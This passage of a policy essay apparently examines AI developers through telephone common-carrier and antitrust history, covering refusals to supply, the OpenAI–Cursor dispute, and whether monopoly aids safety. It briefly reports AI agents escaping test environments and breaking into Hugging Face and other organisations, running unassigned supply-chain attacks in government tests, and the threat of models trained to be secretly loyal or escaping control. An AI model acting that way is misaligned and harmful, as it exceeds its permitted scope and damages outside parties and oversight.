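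Like the 1982 settlement, it confines a monopoly to one stage of production and leaves the next to competitors. But the project would still be the only supplier of pre-trained models, which every competitor would need. It could charge the companies monopoly prices, and they would pass much of the cost on to their customers. Officials would therefore have to regulate the price of a pre-trained model, and they would have difficulty deciding which research costs were reasonable.

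The boundary between pre-training and the training that follows it would blur first. Even if the project never built a larger base model, the private companies could race one another by spending heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training. A regulator could also cap the companies' computing power, but a low cap would leave them with little to do except design products.

The project would need to do some later training itself, since it could not judge how dangerous a model is without testing what further training might bring out. The proposal also allows it to build agents that do AI research. These exceptions could become as important as the "incidental" businesses in the 1956 decree. A project with the best models and its own automated researchers would have great power even if it sold nothing to the public.

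The companies would also need a way to adapt the models. If each company held a copy of the weights, thieves would have more places to steal them from. The project could instead keep the weights and adapt the models for the companies, but it would then see their plans and control their access.

### Limits on using the best models for research

A government could also restrict how a developer uses its best models in its own AI research, to stop a lead from compounding. Suppose a new model makes research 50 percent faster, and the developer uses it privately for four months before releasing it. The developer does six months' work in that time and gains two months on a competitor without such a model. With only one month of private use, it would gain two weeks.

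The Bell System offers little precedent for limiting how a company uses its own technology internally. The decree restricted what AT&T could sell, but AT&T remained free to use computers internally to route calls and keep accounts. Unix, for example, began as an internal tool. The closest precedent is the FCC's rule that AT&T's separate subsidiary could not share computer capacity with the telephone companies. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to run its research agents on separate machines and report how much computing power the agents used.

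Ordinary programming would probably be the first problem. A model that repairs a billing system is not doing AI research, but one that repairs the software for loading training data might be, and the same engineer may ask for both. Models also write practice problems for other models and grade their answers. Applying the rule to all of this would stop much of a developer's daily work, but if it covered only projects the developer called research, the developer could avoid it by calling them something else.

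A limit on private use before release would be easier to check, but it would give the developer a reason to release the model sooner, possibly before testing was finished. A safer rule would allow research use only after the model had passed set safety tests, whether or not the public had access to it. The rule would need an exception for safety research, which also benefits from the best models, but that exception would be hard to enforce because safety work and capability work overlap.

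Breaches would also be harder to discover than under a ban on competing products. A software company would notice if its supplier launched a competing product, and would have reason to complain. If a developer privately used a model for a forbidden purpose, its own employees would be the most likely to know.

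## Duties to serve and to connect

A company that is allowed to compete with its customers can hurt them by refusing to supply them. Common-carrier law limits such refusals by requiring the company to serve its competitors on the same terms as everyone else.

### What a common carrier owes

The Communications Act of 1934 put the common carrier's duties into law for interstate telephone companies. It required a carrier to meet only reasonable requests and banned only unjust discrimination, so a carrier could disconnect a customer who didn't pay, or charge less for calls at night. Railways went well beyond such price differences when they secretly gave lower rates to large companies such as Standard Oil, an example in Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*. A small refiner that paid more to ship the same barrel along the same track could lose a sale even if its oil was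 cheaper to make.

An AI developer could do the same to the companies that build on its models. Suppose two coding tools each use $10 worth of a model per customer every month, and the developer charges one of them, its partner, only $6. The other has to save $4 per customer elsewhere each month to match its competitor's price. Giving the other tool slower answers, or a new model a month late, could do as much damage and would be harder to prove.

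The Act treated connections between carriers separately from service to customers. A carrier had to connect with another carrier if the FCC held a hearing and found the connection necessary or desirable in the public interest. A connection helps a competitor win the carrier's customers, so the carrier has more reason to refuse it, or to make it work badly, than it has to refuse a customer. Someone also has to settle the technical details and divide the revenue. AT&T had voluntarily accepted an early version of this duty in 1913, when it promised to connect independent companies.

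Both duties applied to telephones and other equipment. A customer who attached another manufacturer's telephone wanted ordinary service but had bought from a competitor of Western Electric. AT&T's tariffs, which set conditions as well as prices, banned any attachment the telephone company had not supplied.

### Harm to the network

AT&T defended the ban as protection for the network. A badly made device could put a dangerous voltage on a line that someone was repairing, or send a signal strong enough to disturb other calls. Some devices did pose these dangers, but the ban covered harmless ones too.

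The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear the speaker. It had no electrical connection to the telephone and had been on sale for more than twenty years when its maker complained to the FCC in 1948 about AT&T's ban. The FCC sided with AT&T because it thought unrestricted use of such devices could lower the quality of telephone service generally.

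A federal appeals court overturned the FCC's decision in November 1956. Judge David Bazelon wrote that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The cup did not damage the telephone company's equipment. At worst, it made one conversation harder to hear, and the speaker could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece.

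Unlike the Hush-A-Phone, the Carterfone linked the telephone network to another communications system, two-way radio. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, designed it for people who worked out of reach of a telephone, such as on oil fields. An operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in the device's cradle, which passed sound between the telephone and the radio. AT&T said its tariff banned the device.

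In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones, and nobody had shown that the Carterfone damaged the network. Telephone companies could still propose rules against equipment that caused harm. AT&T then required customers to connect their own equipment through a protective device that the telephone company supplied and charged for. Bell companies' telephones did not need one, so competitors' telephones cost more to use even when they were equally safe.

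A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1970 that uncontrolled connections could harm the network, but that a certification programme could prevent the harm as effectively as protective devices. The FCC adopted such a programme in 1975. As Biunno described it six years later, equipment had to pass tests, be certified as compatible with the network, and be registered. Customers could then buy equipment from any manufacturer, from a basic handset to a computer, and connect it themselves.

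The FCC's published standards covered electrical faults that could harm the network, such as excessive voltage or signal strength. They did not require a telephone to sound good, since its owner could judge that. The standards therefore followed Bazelon's distinction between a user's private risk and harm to other people.

A monopolist can use even a true safety claim to exclude competitors, so it should not decide which products are safe. But an outside judge also needs a technical standard. The FCC had none for attachments when it considered the Hush-A-Phone, and it accepted a general fear of harm to the network. When AT&T wrote the rule on protective devices, it exempted its own telephones. Certification worked better because the standard was public and someone other than AT&T applied it.

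Certifying an AI model would be harder than certifying a telephone. Engineers could measure a telephone's voltage, and could unplug the telephone if they had certified it by mistake. No test shows as reliably whether a model will help with a serious cyberattack, and the same request may come from an attacker or from someone defending a hospital. A standard for access to dangerous capabilities would therefore have to cover the customer and the safeguards as well as the model. A regulator might also have to let a provider refuse access before there was proof of danger, because withdrawing access afterwards would not undo an attack.

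### Sitaraman's test for a utility

Sitaraman published his primer, *AI as a Public Utility*, in October 2026, as the idea was becoming popular. He quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expects intelligence to become a utility like electricity or water. Sitaraman describes a legal tradition that applied not only to power and telephones but also, at various times, to banks, wharves, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses.

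Lawmakers decided which businesses to regulate as utilities by comparing them with existing utilities, not by using a checklist. Sitaraman lists the common features. A utility usually supplies something that people need for many other activities. It usually sells a service rather than a good, which gives it power because customers cannot resell the service to each other. If a railway charges one farmer less than another, the first farmer cannot resell his cheap journey to the second. Utilities also tend to have at least one characteristic that weakens competition.

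Applied to telephones and AI models, these features give a mixed result.

| Feature | Bell telephone service | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Input to many other activities | Yes | Yes |
| Service rather than a good | Yes | Yes, unless people can download the model |
| Natural monopoly or oligopoly | One company in most places | A few companies |
| More valuable as more people use it | Strongly | Weakly |
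| Little choice for a particular customer, or high cost of switching | Yes | For some customers |
| Companies need to connect with one another | Yes | Rarely |

AI models resemble utilities enough to justify asking whether AI companies should have a duty to serve. The case for a duty to connect is weaker, but it would be stronger if AI agents from different companies had to deal with one another directly.

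Sitaraman says the main questions are which layers of the AI industry need regulation and which tools suit each layer. He rejects a single blueprint. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) trace the AI supply chain from chips to applications and suggest several tools from utility law for it: structural separation, bans on discrimination, open access, price regulation and interoperability rules, which make different companies' systems work together. They also discuss public options, which are services that a government provides alongside private ones.

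An open-access rule for cloud computing would require cloud companies to rent chips to AI developers that compete with their own. A similar rule for models would protect companies that sell applications built on them. The case seems stronger for cloud computing, because switching models is often much less work than leaving a cloud provider.

Utility law has goals beyond preventing high prices. Sitaraman lists building infrastructure, keeping service reliable, giving everyone access and limiting the political power of very rich owners. Some of these goals call for faster growth, so he disputes the common view that regulation hinders development. Nearly all of them favour more service to more people, so a government that used utility law for frontier AI would have to add an explicit exception for dangerous capabilities. The developer would have a reason to interpret that exception too broadly.

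### A test for refusals

One way to tell whether a refusal protects the public or the company is to imagine two other customers, one that is as dangerous as the refused customer but does not compete with the company, and one that competes with the company but is not dangerous. If the company would refuse the dangerous customer and serve the competitor, it is probably protecting the public. If it would do the reverse, it is protecting itself.

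A company can easily give the right answer to a hypothetical question, so a regulator should look at how it treats real customers, partners and its own products. AT&T's requirement for protective devices fails this test, because it applied to competitors' telephones but not to AT&T's own.

The danger also has to be to someone other than the developer, which could otherwise call any lost sale a danger. Someone outside the company needs to be able to check the evidence, and the refusal should be no wider than the danger requires. A rule that treats everyone alike but mostly excludes competitors, as AT&T's ban on attachments did, would fail the last condition.

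### Astra's cyber capabilities

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", its own safety framework's level for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI planned to give the full capabilities only to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

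There is good evidence of danger to outsiders. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development after its agents escaped from test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

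These results support keeping the filters on for most users. They are less useful for deciding which users should have them off, because they measure what the model does without being asked rather than what a particular customer would ask it to do.

The restriction on the public version passes the test, since OpenAI refuses the same requests from people who do not compete with it. The restriction also protects OpenAI from blame for an attack, but the public benefits from preventing one too. The selection of testers is harder to judge. If OpenAI admitted its commercial partners and turned away equally qualified security teams at other AI companies, part of the restriction would protect OpenAI's business. Published admission criteria and a right to appeal to someone outside OpenAI would make such favoritism much easier to detect.

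### The Claude Mythos models

Anthropic releases its Claude Mythos models separately from the Fable models it offers to the public. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

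This is a plausible public reason for caution, but Anthropic wrote the threshold, assessed the model and decided how to release it. Even if Anthropic restricted the model purely for safety, a limited release could also benefit it commercially, by saving computing power if there was too little to serve everyone and by giving competitors fewer chances to study or copy the model.

The best evidence of Anthropic's motives would be how it treated a competitor that met its security requirements and wanted the model for defence. Other AI developers are obvious targets for hackers, so they need defensive tools as much as a bank does. If Anthropic refused such a competitor but accepted a less secure customer, that would suggest it was protecting its lead.

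In June 2026, federal restrictions briefly prevented Anthropic and OpenAI from making such decisions themselves. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and that the restrictions on both companies ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

This resembled the FCC's first decision on the Hush-A-Phone, when an outside judge had no published standard to apply. Officials may have lifted the restrictions because the companies fixed a problem or because they negotiated well, and other developers could not tell which. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite Sitaraman and another legal scholar, Timothy Meyer, who find this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary rule-making.

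### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that gives programmers a choice of models from several companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so a customer of OpenAI now belonged to one of OpenAI's competitors.

Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not supply it with Astra at all. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust as the reason. It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service by using the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI also said that Astra's capabilities had increased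 its responsibility for how customers used the model.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic. Anthropic promised Cursor more computing power for Claude the same weekend. Constantin (2026) judged in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that OpenAI had little leverage, since Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, a model it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July.

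The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended access when the November deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement put stronger protections around the use of its models and their output. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind and disclosed almost nothing about the protections.

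### Whom the Cursor decision protected

OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years while selling its own coding tool, Codex. Programmers could also reach OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud service, although Amazon had invested in Anthropic. OpenAI's willingness to deal with some competitors makes its complaint about broken contracts more believable. Musk's testimony also gave outsiders some evidence to check.

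But the harm described in that testimony was mainly to OpenAI. A competitor that trains on a model's output saves research costs, and OpenAI loses part of its lead. The practice could also endanger the public if the competitor's model kept the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. OpenAI did not make that argument in its notice, and it noted that xAI's own terms were similar.

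Astra's dangers cannot fully explain the decision either. The notice covered older models that anyone could use, and OpenAI was about to offer Astra, with its cyber filters, to paying ChatGPT customers. Programmers who brought their own OpenAI accounts could also have kept using its models inside Cursor. Output could then still have passed through SpaceX's software, though OpenAI would have known which programmer was responsible for each account and could have closed that account.

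The refusal therefore seems to have protected mainly OpenAI, perhaps legitimately, since common carriers could also protect themselves from customers who cheated them. A regulator would have to decide whether OpenAI needed to end the contract or could have relied on stricter terms. The December agreement suggests that stricter terms were enough, although SpaceX might not have accepted them without the threat of a cut-off.

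Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, another coding tool, looks more like a refusal based on competition. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, while OpenAI was reportedly considering buying the company. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes the restriction as enforcement of Anthropic's ban on using its models to build competing AI systems. But OpenAI did not own Windsurf at the time, and the reported talks showed no new danger from Windsurf except to Anthropic's business.

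A report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator uses Windsurf as its case study and proposes a neutrality rule much like the ban on discrimination that Ramzanali and Wheeler want. The rule would apply among "similarly situated users", according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*, and would probably help a company in Windsurf's position. In the Cursor case, OpenAI could argue that a customer whose owner had broken its terms was not in a similar situation to other customers, but somebody would still have to judge the evidence.

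Existing European rules would not have helped Cursor much. Constantin notes that the EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who want to leave a provider, but not customers whose provider drops them.

Competition also limited the harm from OpenAI's decision. Cursor could lose the models behind 5 percent of its traffic and stay in business. If the government had protected OpenAI from competitors, the same notice could have destroyed Cursor or forced it to accept whatever terms OpenAI offered. A duty to serve is therefore most important for a developer with a protected market, and a government should impose that duty when it grants the protection.

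### Access while a dispute continues

A regulator would also need to decide what access customers have while a dispute is pending. It could let a developer withhold a capability immediately, and defend the decision afterwards, if the developer had independent evidence that the capability could seriously harm outsiders. If a developer accused a customer of breaking a contract, the regulator could require the developer to keep supplying existing models on the old terms until it ruled, but allow an immediate cutoff if the customer was copying the model or evading its safeguards.

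The rulings would have to come quickly. Hush-A-Phone won in court almost eight years after filing its complaint. OpenAI and SpaceX settled their dispute in a little over three months, but even in that time a coding tool without Astra could have lost many customers.

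## Whether protection from competition would make a developer safer

Duties to serve limit the harm a protected company can do to its customers. A government would still need a reason to protect an AI developer in the first place, and market costs do not clearly supply one. The most serious reason is safety: a company that did not fear its rivals could take longer to test a model, or keep it off the market altogether. The argument has four premises:

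1. Rivalry pushes developers to cut safety work so that they can release models sooner.
2. Protection from competition would remove that pressure.
3. A protected developer would use the time and money it gained for safety, or a regulator could make it do so.
4. The gain in safety would outweigh the harm from concentrating power in one company and losing the checks that rivals provide.

The argument depends on all four. For example, if rivalry makes developers careless but protection leaves the most worrying rivals in place, the public would get a monopoly and little extra safety.

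### Whether rivalry makes developers careless

The clearest sign that competition affects caution is a change Anthropic made to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for developing and releasing more dangerous models. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

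Anthropic's explanation of when it would keep going closely fits the premise that protection from competition would make a developer safer, because it makes a pause depend on how near the competitors are. It is weaker evidence that a company without competitors would pause, since it doesn't show that Anthropic would stop when far ahead. A developer that judges its own lead can also keep deciding that the lead is too small to pause.

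The heads of several laboratories publicly discussed the problem in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Musk wrote "Dario is right".

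According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

Amodei's proposals suggest that rivalry discourages the kinds of caution that would slow a company down. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own because they need not delay it much. A company that slowed down could lose its lead, and he proposed that the industry coordinate a slowdown. But rivalry can also increase scrutiny, as Altman's promise to match Anthropic shows.

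Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes how competition can produce "races to the top". Competitors have reason to examine one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. A bank, for example, may notice if a model leaks its files and will pay for one that doesn't, but it is much less likely to know whether the same model would help a stranger attack a hospital, or to pay extra to prevent it.

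Competition did not stop OpenAI from delaying work in 2026. The company suspended some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI had already found a problem in both cases, so these decisions show how a developer facing competition reacts to a failure, but not how much care it takes beforehand.

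Faulty testing caused some of the year's worst incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations the company had set up incorrectly. One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation that failed to isolate them.

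Haste may have contributed to these mistakes, but both companies made them while testing for dangerous abilities, which is the work that competition supposedly makes them skip. A monopolist could set up a test just as badly. Competition seems to discourage long delays, which give rivals time to catch up, but it seems a less convincing explanation for ordinary mistakes.

### Rivals that a national grant would leave in place

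Congress could give one company the only licence to train frontier models in the United States, but a Chinese developer would not need that licence. Congress also could not recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded. In September 2026 Xiaomi claimed the highest score among open-weight models, ahead of two other models from Chinese companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026).

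How much time a developer would gain from protection depends on which competitors remain. Suppose an American developer is two months ahead of its nearest domestic rival and six months ahead of its nearest foreign one. It can delay its next model by two months before anyone catches up. If the government removes the domestic rival, the developer can delay by six. Protection would give it four more months for safety work, but it would still be racing the foreign rival.

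The foreign developer might also react. If it worked 50 percent faster, it would catch up in four months, and protection would provide two extra months instead of four. Forethought thinks China would probably speed up if the United States merged its projects, and would try harder to steal the resulting model.

Merging American projects could also widen the lead, because one developer would have all their computing power. But Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and less innovative. It also argues that a government that created a single project to beat China would find it hard to tell that project to stop at the critical moment, even if the project was far ahead.

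The government can slow foreign rivals by restricting exports of advanced chips, but those restrictions help American developers whether there is one or five, so they are not a reason to create a monopoly.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies developing AGI sell shares to people and governments around the world, including in countries that compete with the United States. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. A government that owned part of the leading company would share in the rewards, so it would have less to lose if that company succeeded. Bostrom concedes that this would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, though it might make those projects a little less urgent.

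Some pressure would remain even without foreign competitors. Investors would still want a return, and Forethought notes that teams inside a single project could race one another.

### Evidence from nuclear power

Even if protection gave a developer more time and money, the developer might spend them on something other than safety. AT&T, for example, used its secure position to stop research on magnetic recording. Nuclear power offers a more systematic test because American regulators recorded unsafe events at both protected and competing plants.

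Before the late 1990s, local monopolies with regulated prices ran most American nuclear plants. As some states opened electricity generation to competition, utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman concluded in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety improved after the transfers, though some policymakers had feared that these companies would neglect it to increase their profits.

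The figures below come from an earlier version of the study, in Hausman's dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013). She compared the transferred reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, 103 reactors in all, using the same difference-in-differences method as Watzinger and Schnitzer's study of the Bell breakup. This comparison assumes that states opened their markets for reasons unrelated to nuclear safety. The two groups had similar safety records from 1996 to 1998, before any of the transfers.

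| Measure | Change after transfer | Change for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35% | −42% |
| Total radiation exposure of workers | −25% | Larger, but imprecise |
| Average exposure per worker | −18% | Larger, but imprecise |

The last column adjusts for the extra time that transferred reactors spent running, which gave more opportunity for something to go wrong. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, whom Hausman cites, found that the transfers raised operating efficiency by ten percentage points.

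Unsafe events are rare, so the estimates in the middle column are imprecise. The average reactor had slightly less than one unplanned shutdown or power change a year, so a 17 percent reduction would mean about eight fewer a year across 50 reactors. A large increase is unlikely, though, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for unplanned events and enforcement actions exclude a rise of more than about 6 percent.

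Hausman attributes the improvement to the cost of an outage. She puts running costs at 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for plants that burn fossil fuels. If a fossil-fuel plant sets the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $450,000 a day above its running costs, and its owner loses that money each day a fault keeps the reactor shut down. A regulated utility could often charge its customers for replacement power, so it had less reason to prevent faults.

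Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the unplanned events after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller and less significant improvement in safety, which became insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence that competition made plants safer is therefore weak, but even the replication gives no sign that protected plants had been safer.

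The results may also depend on the country. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied the reliability of nuclear plants worldwide, which is related to safety but distinct from it. He found that the effects of opening electricity markets to competition varied widely, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

In a summary of her study for the London School of Economics, Hausman gives three reasons for caution. Nobody could measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume it rises and falls with smaller failures. Plant owners also had limited liability for a catastrophe, so they had too little reason to prevent one. Finally, her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep earning money by running an unsafe reactor.

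An AI developer's incentives are further from this ideal, because a dangerous model can keep answering paying customers, while a dangerous reactor usually has to stop producing electricity. The nuclear companies were also operating existing plants rather than racing to build a more powerful reactor, so the study provides little evidence about whether rivalry makes AI developers rush. It is more relevant to whether a company with protected revenue will spend that revenue on safety, and it gives no reason to expect this.

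Hausman adds that her result might not hold for a plant about to close, because its owner would have no future profits to protect. There is some support for this concern from airlines, where the economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable companies tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. A struggling AI developer might likewise take risks that a profitable one would not. That possibility is a reason to watch companies in financial trouble, and perhaps to require them to keep money in reserve, but it does not show that a profitable developer needs a monopoly to be safe.

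Nuclear regulation also weakens the claim that a government must protect a developer from competition to make it safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised both groups of reactors and does not appear to have enforced its rules differently for either. A regulator strong enough to control an AI monopolist may also be able to control several competing developers.

A regulator can watch one company more easily than four, particularly when few people have the technical skill to do it, but it then has nothing to compare that company with. The FCC had this problem with Western Electric's prices. An AI regulator that saw only one developer's safety tests might not realise that a better test was possible.

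### The cost of having one developer

Forethought considered what would change if a single project did all Western work on AGI. Fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose misconduct. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have to use worse ones. It would probably also work very closely with the American government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of the country, perhaps by training models to be secretly loyal to them.

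Limits like those proposed for a single pre-training project could reduce these dangers. But a competitor has to sell good models to survive, while a monopolist would do so only because a rule required it. Once the monopolist was powerful enough, it might be able to get the rule changed.

Security is harder to judge. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would attract more determined attacks. Some critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the least secure one, since a thief needs to steal just one model. This objection is strong if all the projects have equally capable models, but weaker if the least secure project's model is a year behind the others.

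Having fewer developers could also reduce risk even if none of them were rushing. If four developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of building a disastrous system, the chance that at least one of them did would be 19 percent. However, developers use similar methods and could easily share blind spots, so these chances are not really independent. A single project with everyone's computing power might also train just as many models.

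Forethought guesses that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though it says this is very uncertain. Its conclusion depends partly on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which is lower than many people's estimates.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a single project would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a tenth but raise the risk of someone seizing power from 2 to 4 percent. If the risk of losing control starts at 10 percent, the project removes one percentage point of risk and adds two. If it starts at 50 percent, the project removes five points and adds two. People who disagree only about that starting risk could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the project is safer.

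Bostrom describes a private version of the single project, run by a publicly traded American company he calls AGI Corp. Governments could help it get far ahead by subsidizing it and restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. AGI Corp could buy those competitors, and the United States could agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. The government could also ban anyone else from running such a project. In return, officials could stop AGI Corp from selling an unsafe product, or halt development until it met safety standards.

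He does not say whether one company would be better than several. He writes that competition should bring faster progress and lower prices if AGI is much like earlier technologies. But if AGI poses extraordinary risks, the leading company may need to pause at a critical point so that its safety researchers can catch up, and close competitors would make pausing harder.

Selling shares worldwide would spread AGI Corp's profits more widely than its voting power. In one of Bostrom's examples, some shares carry one vote and others carry a thousand. A founder who owned 1 percent of the company in thousand-vote shares could then outvote the other 99 percent by about ten to one if everyone else held one-vote shares. Bostrom stresses that the figures are only examples, and he would like votes to be widely distributed too.

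His plan has a larger problem as a bargain over safety. To reassure investors, the government would promise not to nationalise AGI Corp or impose punitive taxes on it. The company could put data centres abroad to make them harder to seize, and foreign governments might get a way to shut down its data centres in the United States. AT&T made its concessions in 1913 because it feared public ownership and a breakup, whereas AGI Corp would get assurances against both at the start.

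The government would still have the power to halt development, which is a serious threat in principle, but it might hesitate to use that power against the only supplier of a technology that its army and economy had come to depend on. Bostrom suggests embedding officials in the company or creating an oversight board, which would help the government discover problems but would not give it another supplier.

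### The charge that developers want to shut out rivals

Many people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to get protection from competitors. The columnist Ann Coulter makes this accusation in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, published in The American Conservative. She relies on the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulation often benefits the companies it regulates. Large companies can afford compliance costs that may be too high for new ones. A safety rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company earning $25 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $100 million.

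The history of the telephone industry gives the charge some support. Theodore Vail asked for regulation, and AT&T's market share rose under it. Later the company used a real concern about damage to the network to justify banning competitors' harmless devices.

Coulter also claims that airlines predicted more crashes if they had to compete, and that fatal crashes instead fell steeply after deregulation. She gives no source for the figures. Congress ended federal control of fares and routes but kept federal safety rules for aircraft and pilots, so even if she is right, the example supports only competition under safety regulation.

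The best reply to her accusation is that a company can profit from a warning that is also true. In 2026 outsiders supplied some of the evidence of danger. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI realized that its own agents had probably carried it out, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra independently. Amodei's proposals would also impose costs on Anthropic, and he did not ask for an exclusive licence.

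The reply is weaker for some proposals than for others. A coordinated slowdown could help today's leaders keep their positions, so even Amodei had a commercial interest in part of what he proposed. Lawmakers could test a developer's sincerity by applying a rule only to the largest companies, which would leave newcomers free to grow. A large developer that supported such a rule would be accepting a burden that its smaller competitors escaped. If it insisted instead that safety required an exclusive licence for itself, Coulter's accusation would be much harder to answer.

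### Letting rivals coordinate on safety

A government could keep several developers and still reduce racing between them by allowing them to cooperate on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains how antitrust law may discourage this. The Sherman Act bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering the companies' reasons, and an agreement to delay AI models could count as restricting output.

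The risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers also pause similar work. Felstead assesses four versions of this scheme.

| Version | How the pause happens | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low |
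| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with one another | High |
| Shared auditor | Each developer agrees to pause when the same auditor tells it to | Uncertain |
| Legal requirement | The law orders developers to pause | None |

OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious competitor comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Felstead thinks it would probably be legal for OpenAI to stop competing if it made that decision alone. But helping would require an agreement with the competitor, which could make the whole arrangement illegal.

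Sharing safety tests is less risky because it does not have to limit what anyone sells. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. This kind of outside check would disappear if only one developer remained. Testing would be more useful before release, when the developer could fix a problem without withdrawing the model from customers, but a competitor would then see unreleased work.

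Felstead suggests clearer guidance from regulators and new legislation modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research. Courts already treat standards bodies more leniently, weighing benefits against harm, and he says a shared auditor might qualify as a standards body.

Developers allowed to coordinate could still use that permission to form a cartel. For example, two developers might agree not to undercut each other's prices and say they needed the money for safety research. Felstead warns that courts could treat this as illegal price-fixing even if the developers were sincere.

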